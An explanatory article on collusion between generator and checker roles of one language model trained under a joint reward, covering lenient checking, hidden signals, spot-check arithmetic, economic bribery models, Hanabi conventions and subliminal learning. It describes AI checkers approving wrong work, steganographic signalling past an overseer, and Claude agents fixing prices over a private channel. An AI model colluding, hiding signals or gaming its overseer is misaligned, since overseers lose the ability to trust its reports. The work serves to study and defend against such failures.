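# Collusion and hidden signals between roles played by one language model under a joint reward

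## What does it mean for one model to play several roles under a joint reward?

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. The same weights respond differently to different instructions, so a developer can run several copies of one model and give each its own job. For example, one copy can write an answer and another can look for mistakes in it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained a single model in two or more such roles, in some cases with one score for what the roles achieved together.

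The arrangement saves memory and often improves results. But checking assumes that the checker gains nothing when a bad answer gets through, and the arrangement weakens that assumption. If both copies receive more reward whenever the pair scores well, training may shape them to satisfy whoever assigns the score, even if the work gets worse. Researchers call this collusion. Whether training produces it, in which forms and against whom, is an empirical question, and most of the evidence is recent.

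### One policy, several prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and error, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. The model is therefore a policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. A role is a part that the model plays under its own prompt, the instructions that come before the text. The generator and checker roles share the same weights and differ only in their input. The generator, which produces an answer, is π_θ(· | generator prompt, problem), and the checker, which approves or rejects the answer, is π_θ(· | checker prompt, problem, answer).

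Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, built a system of this kind for competition mathematics, with a generator and a checker. Each role's prompt contains a statement that it belongs to an expert team, then the problem, then whatever its teammate has written so far. The generator is asked to solve the problem step by step. The checker is asked to review each step and then end with "approve" or "reject". A rejection sends the problem back to the generator, for at most two rounds in total. Feng and colleagues ran the system both with a shared policy (one set of trained weights for both roles) and with separate policies (one set for each role).

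Two copies of a model share every habit stored in the weights, and when both roles use one policy, any change that training makes for one role also affects the other. The copies do not share a working memory, so the checker receives only the text in its prompt and has no access to the computation that produced the answer.

### Training two roles on one score

For example, one copy of a model, the generator, writes a proof, and a second copy grades it. The trainer then updates the model's weights using a single score for the pair.

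The trainer gives the pair the same problem several times. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the attempts differ. Each attempt is a whole interaction, with a proof, a verdict and perhaps a revision. An overseer, which may be a person, another model or a simple program, stands outside the roles, judges each attempt and gives it a score R. The trainer then compares the attempts with one another by computing for each an advantage:

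A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Finally, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, with a cap on the size of each update. This procedure is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most of the systems described below use it or a close variant.

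A joint reward is one score for the outcome of the whole interaction, given to every role. In the example, the tokens of the proof and the verdict all receive the +1.73. Feng and colleagues changed the averaging so that each role's advantage uses the mean and spread of scores across the attempts in which that role was active, but both roles still received the same underlying score.

The update therefore contains no information about which role was responsible for the score. A careless approval of a proof that happens to be right is reinforced as much as a careful one. This luck tends to average out over many attempts, since careless approvals also occur in failed attempts. But a systematic gap between the score and what the overseer wants remains, and training will push both roles to exploit it.

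How much the checker can gain by approving bad work depends on where the score comes from. In the system of Feng and colleagues, a program compares the final answer with a known one and awards 1 or 0, so the checker gains nothing by approving a wrong answer. A proof has no final answer to compare, so an overseer who lacks the time to read every line will rely on the checker's report. Approval then begins to earn reward whether or not the proof is correct.

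### Systems that train one model in several roles

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most literal example. One model speaks for every participant in a conversation, each under its own persona prompt. In SOTOPIA, a set of two-person social scenarios, GPT-5 scored each participant on seven criteria, and each participant's total became its own reward. In the party game Werewolf, where a hidden team of werewolves tries to outlast the villagers, every player on the winning side received 1 and every player on the losing side 0, with a discount for players eliminated early. That reward is joint within a team and opposed between teams. Jiang and colleagues observed werewolves supporting each other's claims and deflecting suspicion from each other. This is normal play in Werewolf, but the same behaviour between a generator and its checker would be collusion.

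They also describe the credit problem from the proof example. When the only score comes at the end, a poor turn mid-conversation can receive a high advantage because the episode ended well. They countered this by first training the model on high-quality example conversations, by filtering out poor turns and by stopping training early, and they report that training fails easily without these measures.

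DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a task similar to the running example's but very different rewards. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the final model both writes and verifies proofs, but the two roles were trained in turn. The checker came first and was rewarded for matching the scores mathematicians had given to proofs (0, 0.5 or 1), with a further factor for whether the faults it named were real. The generator then started from the checker's weights and trained against the checker's scores. A later step merged both abilities into one set of weights, which the next round's checker started from. The checker was never rewarded for the generator doing well. The generator's reward did combine a score for its proof (weighted 0.76) with a score for its own assessment of that proof (weighted 0.24), but the assessment was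 rewarded only for agreeing with the separate checker.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs in the same training step. Test cases provided the ground truth for both roles, and the training objective was a weighted sum of the generator's and checker's rewards. Other systems use one shared policy as both coordinator and workers. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this with a planner and its workers, optimising one global objective across all of them, and *CoSTA* (2026) uses the same arrangement to answer questions about facts that change over time.

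In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPIRAL* (2025), one policy plays both sides of games such as Kuhn poker under a zero-sum reward, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is self-play, training in which a model interacts with copies of itself. The zero-sum reward contrasts with a joint reward because the two copies cannot both gain within the game.

The reasons for training one model in several roles are mostly practical. One set of weights takes less GPU memory than two, and Liu and colleagues add that a model improving at one side of a game automatically gives the other side a stronger opponent. Singh and colleagues wanted a checker that keeps up with its generator, since a checker trained on old answers falls behind. They also found that learning to check made the model better at writing programs, by up to 8.7% on one benchmark. Jiang and colleagues wanted training that needs little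 human supervision. Accuracy is a weaker argument for sharing weights because the results are mixed. With the improved averaging, Feng and colleagues' smaller model did better on mathematics with separate policies (61.1% against 59.0%), while their larger one did better with a shared policy (62.3% against 60.7%).

### Three things that "collusion" can mean

Definitions of collusion between AI systems differ in what they require. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) starts from secretive cooperation at the expense of others and extends the term to unwanted cooperation between AI systems in general, noting that intent may be hard to ascribe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires secrecy and defines collusion as agents getting around the rules and objectives of a system's designer. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026)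 defines collusion by the agents' actions rather than their intentions, but requires that they communicate, at least implicitly.

Roles played by one model can be said to collude when they act together to raise their reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the oversight. This definition doesn't require intent, because training raises the probability of whatever tended to precede a high score. It also doesn't require the roles to exchange messages. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that share one policy, check each other's work, and come to accept it without the evidence the rules demand. They point out that this process doesn't require an intent to deceive. The definition still covers three different behaviours, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

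In **lenient checking**, the checker approves proofs with gaps that it would have rejected before training. No signal passes between the roles, and the checker may be just as lenient with proofs from another source. An overseer who rereads a sample of the approved proofs will notice the gaps.

Roles trained under a joint reward can develop an arbitrary shared convention. If a few proofs that close with some stock phrase happen to win approval and a high score early in training, the update makes the phrase more likely in proofs and approval more likely after the phrase. With enough repetition, the phrase works as a password. The overseer can read it but has no reason to attach meaning to it. Another training run might have settled on a different phrase, and a checker from that run would ignore this one.

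A **covert signal** is text that carries information the overseer does not see in it. For example, the generator might choose between two equally natural wordings to show the checker which step of the proof is unsound, so that the checker can focus its report on the other steps. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which language models exchanged secrets this way without an overseer detecting them. That work shows that models can do this, but not whether a joint reward leads them to do it.

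A covert signal needs a convention so that the receiver can decode it, but a convention doesn't have to hide anything. Leniency takes less training than a convention, because only one role has to change, rather than two in step. A covert signal takes the most training, because it also requires some pressure towards concealment. On those grounds alone, we would expect lenient checking to be common and covert signals to be rare.

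Not everything that researchers call collusion fits the scheme. Singh and colleagues warn that in naive versions of their set-up the generator and checker "collude to maximize reward without improving actual capabilities", and they describe two ways for training to collapse. In one, the checker gives every program a middling score, which is never badly wrong. This is ordinary reward hacking by a single role, because it needs no help from the generator. In the other, the generator submits empty programs and the checker is rewarded for correctly marking them wrong, which defeats the purpose of the training. The generator's own reward gives it nothing for an empty program, so it presumably learns to submit them through the weights it shares with the checker.

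### Honest cooperation and shared mistakes

A joint reward is meant to encourage cooperation, which can look much like collusion from outside. For example, a generator that learns to number its steps so that the checker can find errors faster has established a convention with the checker, as colluding roles might, but this convention also helps the overseer. A rise in approvals doesn't distinguish cooperation from collusion either. If the checker approved 40 of every 100 proofs before training and approves 80 afterwards, the generator may have improved so that 80 are now correct, or the checker may have become too lenient while the number of correct proofs is still 40. Only someone who can judge the proofs without relying on the checker can tell which happened.

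Two copies of one model may also make the same mistake without any reward involved. If the weights encode a false lemma, the generator will use it and the checker will accept it. There is good evidence that models grade their own work too leniently even before joint training. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and grade a proof in a single response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to approve their own wrong answers.

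Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents showed both correlated behaviour and collusion. As Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) reports, agents with the same model and context tended to repeat the same actions, so they could all make the same error. In a pricing game, agents told to maximise their individual profit used a private channel to agree on minimum prices, and when Anthropic restricted communication, they matched prices to the cent on a public board. The private agreement is plainly collusion. The matching prices alone would be weaker evidence, because identical agents with identical costs might well set the same price independently.

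Joint training can also turn a shared mistake into something closer to collusion. If the overseer misses the false lemma as well, every approved proof that uses it earns a high score, and training reinforces both the use of the lemma and its approval. The informative comparison is therefore between the jointly trained model and the same model before joint training, or after training without the joint reward.

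Systems differ in what oversees the roles, and so in how much room the roles have to collude. Feng and colleagues check their pair of roles against an answer key, which the roles cannot change by agreeing with each other. In Jiang and colleagues' social scenarios, the overseer is another language model that reads the conversation and might be swayed by persuasive text. DeepSeekMath-V2 began with human experts, but an automatic procedure replaced them in the last two rounds of training. It labelled each proof based on many verification runs by models trained for checking. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the overseer in those rounds consisted largely of models from the same line as the one playing the roles.

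## When does a joint reward pay the roles to collude?

Simple arithmetic is often enough to tell, before training, whether two roles would gain from colluding. Suppose the generator has written a wrong answer. If both roles get more reward when the checker approves it than when the checker rejects it, they both gain by deceiving the overseer.

### Four sources of reward

| What decides the reward | What an approved wrong answer earns | Joint gain from deception |
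|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, such as an answer key | Nothing | None, if the key covers the whole task |
| The checker's own verdict | The full reward | Always |
| An outside overseer who sees part of the work | The full reward, unless the overseer notices | When the overseer notices too rarely |
| A judge who pays a zero-sum reward | A gain for one role and an equal loss for the other | None within the game |

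When reward depends on an answer key, the roles gain nothing from a false approval, but many tests cover only part of a task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and scored it with a program that checked only the last two digits. A wrong answer earned full reward if those two digits were correct. A generator and checker rewarded by that program would both gain from such answers. Even with a complete test, the roles can gain by colluding if one can make the other's job trivially easy, as with the empty programs that Singh and colleagues warn about.

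The gain from collusion is largest when the checker's verdict is the reward. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response and then checks it against a list of the prompt's requirements. The reward is the fraction of requirements it marks as satisfied, so a response that meets two of three should earn 2/3. With a separate, fixed checker, training can raise the reward only by producing responses that the checker scores higher. When both roles share weights, training can also raise it by making the checker say yes more often, and a checker that always says yes gives every response a perfect score. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. A developer who judges progress by the reward will be misled, even though there is no outside overseer for the roles to deceive.

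Most oversight falls between these two cases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a human evaluator who judges an agent's work on a computer from a log file. The agent can keep error messages out of the log, and this maximises its reward if the evaluator thinks concealment is unlikely enough. In a companion example, an evaluator who is too sceptical of a log with little output trains the agent to add detail that the evaluator would rather not read. When an overseer relies on a checker's report, that report serves as the log, and the checker who writes it shares a reward with the role it checks.

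Two roles with a zero-sum reward cannot both gain by colluding, although a debate between them may still mislead the judge. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) combines opposed roles with ground truth. One role turns a solver's answer into a proof that is easy to check, a second tries to write a convincing proof of an incorrect answer, and the checker earns reward for telling correct from incorrect. The paper proves that if the checker commits to its strategy first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the first role represents the solver's answer faithfully and the checker accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones. The checker earns no reward for approval itself, but the trainer needs to know the right answers.

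### A constructed example with spot checks

The numbers in this example are invented. An overseer pays both roles 1 for an approved answer and 0 for a rejected one. With probability q, a spot check tests an approved answer, and if the answer is wrong, both roles receive −L instead of 1. Suppose the checker has found an error. Rejecting the answer earns 0, while approving it earns, on average:

(1 − q) − qL = 1 − q(1 + L)

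The expected reward for approving a wrong answer is positive whenever q is below 1/(1 + L). With L = 4, the threshold is 0.20. If the overseer tests one approved answer in ten, approving a wrong one earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the pair does best by approving every wrong answer. If the overseer tests three in ten, the average falls to −0.5, and the pair does best by rejecting them.

If the generator can revise a rejected answer, the joint reward can favour an honest verdict in the first round and a lenient one in the last. Suppose the generator gets one revision and repairs the answer half the time. At q = 0.1, rejecting first and then approving whatever comes back earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for approving straight away. The gain from leniency then comes from problems that the generator cannot solve.

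Spot checks can deter a checker from approving errors it has found but still give it little reason to look for them. Suppose q = 0.3 and the generator is right nine times in ten. A checker that reads everything and approves only correct answers earns 0.9 per answer, while one that approves everything unread earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. Careful reading adds only 0.05 per answer, and less as the generator improves. Luo and colleagues derive a related result for peer reviewers, where the penalty needed to deter unsupported approval grows with the peer's accuracy.

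Under GRPO, a huge penalty makes up for rare spot checks less well than the threshold formula suggests, because GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Take eight attempts at one problem, all with wrong answers, where the checker approves four and rejects four. If a spot check catches one of the approvals, that attempt's advantage cannot fall below −√7, or about −2.65, however large the penalty L is. With a huge penalty, the three approvals that escaped also get almost the same positive advantage as the four rejections. Averaged over all possible spot-check outcomes, the update for this group favours approval until the spot-check probability q reaches about 0.25, even with an unlimited penalty. With L = 4, the threshold for this group is about 0.32 instead of the formula's 0.20. The formula holds if scores are not divided by the spread.

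### What one bit is worth

In the example so far, the generator has nothing useful to tell the checker. That changes if some wrong answers are safer to approve than others and only the generator knows which. Suppose L is still 4, but half the wrong answers face a spot check with probability 0.4 and the other half face none. Approving a risky answer gives an expected reward of 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, and approving a safe one gives +1. A checker that cannot tell them apart averages 0 whether it approves all the wrong answers or rejects them all.

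Suppose the generator can also pass the checker one bit, meaning "safe" or "risky". The checker approves the safe half of the wrong answers for +1 each and rejects the risky half for 0, so the pair averages 0.5 per wrong answer. The value of a signal is the average reward from choosing the best verdict case by case, minus the average reward from the best single verdict for all cases.

By that measure, many signals are worth nothing. If half the wrong answers have a 5% chance of being checked and half have a 15% chance, approval earns more than rejection in both cases, so knowing which half an answer is in changes no verdict. If all of them have a 30% chance, rejection is always better. A signal has value only when the risk is below the threshold for some answers and above it for others, and the checker cannot tell them apart. In the example, the signal is valuable because the overseer's checks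 are predictable. The overseer tests 20% of approved wrong answers overall. If it made the same number of checks at random across all of them, every approval would earn an average reward of 0 and the generator's bit would be worthless.

When both roles share weights, the generator can know more than the checker only from its context, such as the output of a tool that the checker never sees. The checker also has access to anything the weights have learned about the overseer's habits. If the overseer doesn't read the messages, an open signal works as well as a hidden one, so concealment earns extra reward only when the overseer reads the messages and acts on them.

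### The supervisor whom a worker can bribe

One remedy is to give the checker a separate bonus b for each correct verdict. In the earlier case, where every approved answer faces a 10% spot check, approving a wrong answer earns the checker 0.5 on average. Rejecting it now earns b, so the checker does better by rejecting once b exceeds 0.5. But the overseer has to know which verdicts were correct. If it tests only one rejection in ten, the bonus for each correct rejection it confirms must exceed 5 to keep the average above 0.5. It cannot give the bonus for kinds of answer that it never tests.

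Economists arrived at much the same remedy by studying supervisors who take bribes. The standard model comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986), and *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains it plainly. An owner employs a worker who produces θ + a, where θ is the worker's productivity, either high or low, and a is effort. The worker knows θ, but the owner doesn't. A highly productive worker can therefore slack off and pass for an unproductive one, so the owner has to pay productive workers extra, called an information rent, to prevent this.

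The owner can also hire a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the worker's productivity. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. An honest supervisor who finds proof of high productivity saves the owner the rent. But a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by keeping quiet, and the worker is willing to share the rent in return for silence. Tirole assumes that the two can make a secret deal and hold each other to it. They then behave, in Mookherjee's words, "as if they are a single player" whose payoff is the sum of theirs.

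Tirole shows that the owner can do no better than a collusion-proof contract, which leaves the supervisor and worker nothing to gain from a deal with each other. The contract rewards the supervisor for evidence of high productivity. It also weakens the worker's incentives, which shrinks the worker's rent and so the money available for a bribe. Both measures can reduce the owner's profit. A supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends on whether evidence turns up, and a worker with weaker incentives puts in less effort. If the supervisor is indifferent to risk, the owner loses nothing. If the supervisor will bear no risk, the owner cannot leave the worker any rent, and output falls.

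The bonus b corresponds to the reward for evidence in Tirole's model, but the other incentives differ in two ways. Tirole's supervisor has no reason to stay silent unless the worker pays for it, whereas under a joint reward the overseer already rewards the checker for approving. The roles also cannot transfer reward to each other. At q = 0.1, a false approval earns each role 0.5. A worker and supervisor could pool these gains, so the owner would have to offer the supervisor more than 1 to break up the deal. Because the checker receives only its own reward, an offer of just over 0.5 is enough.

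Other costs in Tirole's model also have no counterpart for language models. One cannot turn the job down, and it needs no compensation for a reward that depends on luck. So economic theory gives some reason to think that deterring collusion should be easier with models than with people, provided the overseer can find out the truth often enough to reward it.

Most of the economic literature assumes that colluders can enforce their secret deal. Mookherjee calls the usual justification, that they have a long-term relationship, "handwaving". This weakness matters less for a jointly trained model, because two roles trained on a joint reward don't need a deal. In this respect they are closer to Tirole's single player than a human supervisor and worker are.

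Later work found that the owner can be protected when the colluders keep information from each other. Che and Kim report a result by Laffont and Martimort that the owner can make the best outcome collusion-proof at no cost if the agents' private information is uncorrelated. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) showed that a supervisor remains valuable even when nobody can verify the supervisor's reports, as long as the supervisor and worker don't know everything about each other when they collude. Unverifiable reports are closer to a checker's situation, because a checker can write "approve" under any proof.

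But this protection probably doesn't carry over to a joint reward. Private information makes collusion harder for humans because each has a reason to mislead the other when they divide the proceeds. Two roles that receive the same score have nothing to divide, so they lack that reason. In the one-bit example, the generator has private information and does best by reporting it truthfully to the checker.

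*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include a worker who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. The closest counterpart here is the checker that approves answers without reading them and gives up only 0.05 per answer.

### Whether training finds the payoff

A reward that favours collusion may not produce it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs. If the checker never approves a wrong answer, no attempt earns the extra 0.5, and the checker may stay honest.

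Moya and colleagues studied how training depends on the initial share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their theory assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so training tends to reinforce them more when they are more common. A second effect can strengthen or oppose this, depending on whether learning to produce correct answers also makes the accepted errors more likely. In a simple simulated task, reward and correctness both rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

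In their digit-replacement experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the program would accept, and 40% answers it would reject. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were correct. They also proved that a record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong.

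The experiment used a fixed program as its checker, and the researchers made the exploit common from the start. It therefore shows that training quickly amplifies an available exploit, but gives little evidence of how often one is available. The starting rate of lenient checking is probably well above zero, since models tend to approve their own wrong answers even before joint training. When Dash and colleagues trained a shared generator and checker on the checker's verdicts without safeguards, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

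Signals are harder for training to find, and the one-bit example shows why. Let g measure how closely the generator's wording tracks which answers are safe, and let c measure how closely the checker's verdict follows the wording, both on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The average reward per wrong answer is gc/2. The generator therefore gains nothing by changing its wording if c is 0, and the checker gains nothing by following the wording if g is 0. When both start at 0, the average update pushes neither role towards a signal, and chance has to create a slight link first. The reward reaches its maximum of 0.5 at both g = c = 1 and g = c = −1, where the wording has the opposite meaning, so which convention emerges is arbitrary.

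Leniency has no such obstacle, because at a 10% spot-check rate every increase in the checker's approval of wrong answers raises the average reward, whatever the generator does. The obstacle to signalling is smaller if g and c are above 0 before joint training begins. For example, a generator may already hedge when unsure of a step, and a checker may already treat hedging as a warning.

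## What does sharing weights add?

A signal between two roles works only if the generator's wording and the checker's response to it change together. If the roles share a policy, training makes both changes in the same weights rather than in two separate sets. This might make coordination easier, because the roles start with the same tendencies and every update to one role can alter the other.

### One update for both roles

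The generator reads a problem x and writes an answer m. The checker reads both and gives a verdict v. Write G and C for the two roles' prompts. Under a shared policy, the probability of the whole interaction is the product of π_θ(m | G, x) and π_θ(v | C, x, m). Training tries to raise the average joint reward J(θ), and the standard formula for the direction in which to move the weights is:

∇J = E[ R · ( ∇ log π_θ(m | G, x) + ∇ log π_θ(v | C, x, m) ) ]

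Here E is the average over many interactions and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space along which a quantity rises fastest. Moving the weights along the first gradient, s_G, makes the generator's answer more probable, and moving them along the second, s_C, makes the checker's verdict more probable. The same score R multiplies both gradients. GRPO uses the advantage A in place of R.

The same score also multiplies both gradients when the policies are separate, but then s_G moves only the generator's weights and s_C only the checker's. The difference lies in the side effects. After a small update of size η, the log-probability of the checker's verdict changes by about ηA‖s_C‖² with separate policies. With a shared policy it changes by about:

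ηA( ‖s_C‖² + s_G · s_C )

The extra term measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and the formula does not fix its sign. When the term is positive, reinforcing the way the generator wrote an answer also reinforces the verdict that the answer received. When it is zero, sharing weights adds nothing to that update. When it is negative, learning one role undoes some of the learning in the other.

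The one-bit example shows what this could do to a signal. The average reward in that example was gc/2, where g measures how closely the generator's wording tracks which wrong answers are safe and c measures how closely the checker's verdict follows the wording. Suppose the gradients of g and c both have length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then g changes at a rate of (c + ρg)/2 and c at a rate of (g + ρc)/2. With separate policies, ρ is 0. With a shared policy and ρ = 0.5, a signal that has just begun to form grows 1.5 times as fast as it would with separate policies. But sharing weights cannot start a signal, because if g and c are both exactly 0, neither changes, whatever ρ is.

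The common starting point may matter more. A model that hedges when it is unsure probably also reads hedging as a sign of doubt, so g and c might both start at 0.2. The average reward is then 0.02, and training strengthens both. Two unrelated models might start at g = 0.2 and c = −0.2, because one uses a phrase to express confidence and the other reads it as bluster. With separate policies, training then shrinks both numbers towards 0, and a shared signal has to arise by chance. Developers can keep the common starting point without the coupled updates by giving each role its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights on top of a frozen base model.

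### Conventions in cooperative games

Researchers have compared shared and separate weights for decades in small cooperative games, using networks much simpler than language models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports win rates for teams of agents in StarCraft battles. On the map with the widest gap, teams with shared weights won 90.6% of the time and teams with separate weights won 13.0%. On an easy map, the figures were 100% and 99.1%. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) also found higher average returns with shared weights in every environment except the matrix games, in which agents pick actions from a payoff table.

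These gains are weak evidence about signalling. The benchmark's researchers attribute them to the extra data a shared network gets by learning from every agent's experience. Sharing didn't help in matrix games, which come closest to a pure test of coordination.

Better evidence on conventions comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other limited hints about colour or rank and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents by self-play, using four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where each agent plays with a partner from another training run. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your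 first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The 2.52 is close to a worst case, since many of those pairs differed in network design as well as in the random numbers that started their training. Another self-play agent that Hu and colleagues used scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in those random numbers. Their remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so that a convention tied to a particular colour no longer works. Other-play combined with an extra task that teaches agents to predict which cards are playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for the extra task alone.

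Later work showed that other-play was only a partial solution and that arbitrary conventions are avoidable. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that separate runs of other-play can still produce equally good but incompatible strategies. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent relies only on the literal content of hints. Agents trained this way scored 20.92 without any conventions. After three more rounds, in which each generation learned to interpret the previous generation's moves, they scored 24.10 with themselves and 23.76 with agents from other runs. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that even standard training methods can produce compatible agents if they reward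 enough randomness.

Once conventions exist, removing one may have little effect. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how often plays in Hanabi failed with how often they should fail if hints had only their literal meaning. Agents trained to ignore conventions failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted, and the most convention-reliant agents failed 21.68 points less often. When the researchers blocked a single situation in which the agents relied on conventions, the score barely fell, because the agents could still convey part of the same meaning in other situations. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. If language models behave similarly, an overseer who bans one suspicious phrase may not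 disrupt a signal much.

The Hanabi results show that a joint reward can produce conventions that outsiders cannot use. They don't show what sharing weights adds, because they compare partners who trained together with partners who didn't, rather than shared weights with separate weights. Two separate policies trained together on a joint reward could also settle on a private convention.

### Do copies of a language model already share conventions?

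*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a signalling game without training them for it. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let her partner Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal or stops and earns half a point. The pair earns 10 points if he guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Because the light could mean either animal, two strangers do best if Alice gives up the 5 points to show Bob the animal.

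Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned on the light for a cat and took the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. Several other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, which conveys nothing, so their g in the one-bit example is 0. Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. Coordination got worse, although this should have helped if a model had a settled idea of the natural convention. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time. When told its partner was a copy, it did so about 5% of the time and otherwise just turned on the light.

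The researchers also asked models to write complete strategies for both players as computer code. Two strategies the same model wrote on separate occasions often clashed. But in a related game, programs by five different models coordinated almost perfectly, because they all used the pairing suggested by alphabetical and numerical order. Sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a convention, at least before joint training. Models that learned from similar text may share some conventions even if different companies built them.

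### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Shared weights have a clearer effect when one model trains on another's output. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's text that has no apparent connection with the trait, which they call subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, and the teacher then continues thousands of number sequences. The researchers filter these and train a student on 10,000 of them. The student starts from the same original model as the teacher but never sees the prompt. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. Both students then answer questions about their favourite animal.

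The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The effect also appeared for politicians. The student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But the results varied by trait and model. Training on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the prompt-based version of the experiment produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

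Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and that the teacher's weights then change slightly, for any reason. If the student takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the step cannot point away from the teacher's change. For a student that minimises squared error, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is therefore proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

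*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers a single step near the common start and gives no guarantee for a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a whole run in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. The gradients for imitation and for recognising digits were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Yet when the researchers removed the small part of the imitation gradient that pointed towards recognising digits, accuracy fell to 10%.

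This experiment suggests that a very small s_G · s_C could still matter over many updates when a generator and checker are trained jointly. The theorem doesn't apply to that case, because it relies on one model imitating the other. A checker trained on a joint reward learns to give verdicts that score well, whether or not they resemble the generator's text. Reinforcing that text could make the checker more lenient, stricter or neither.

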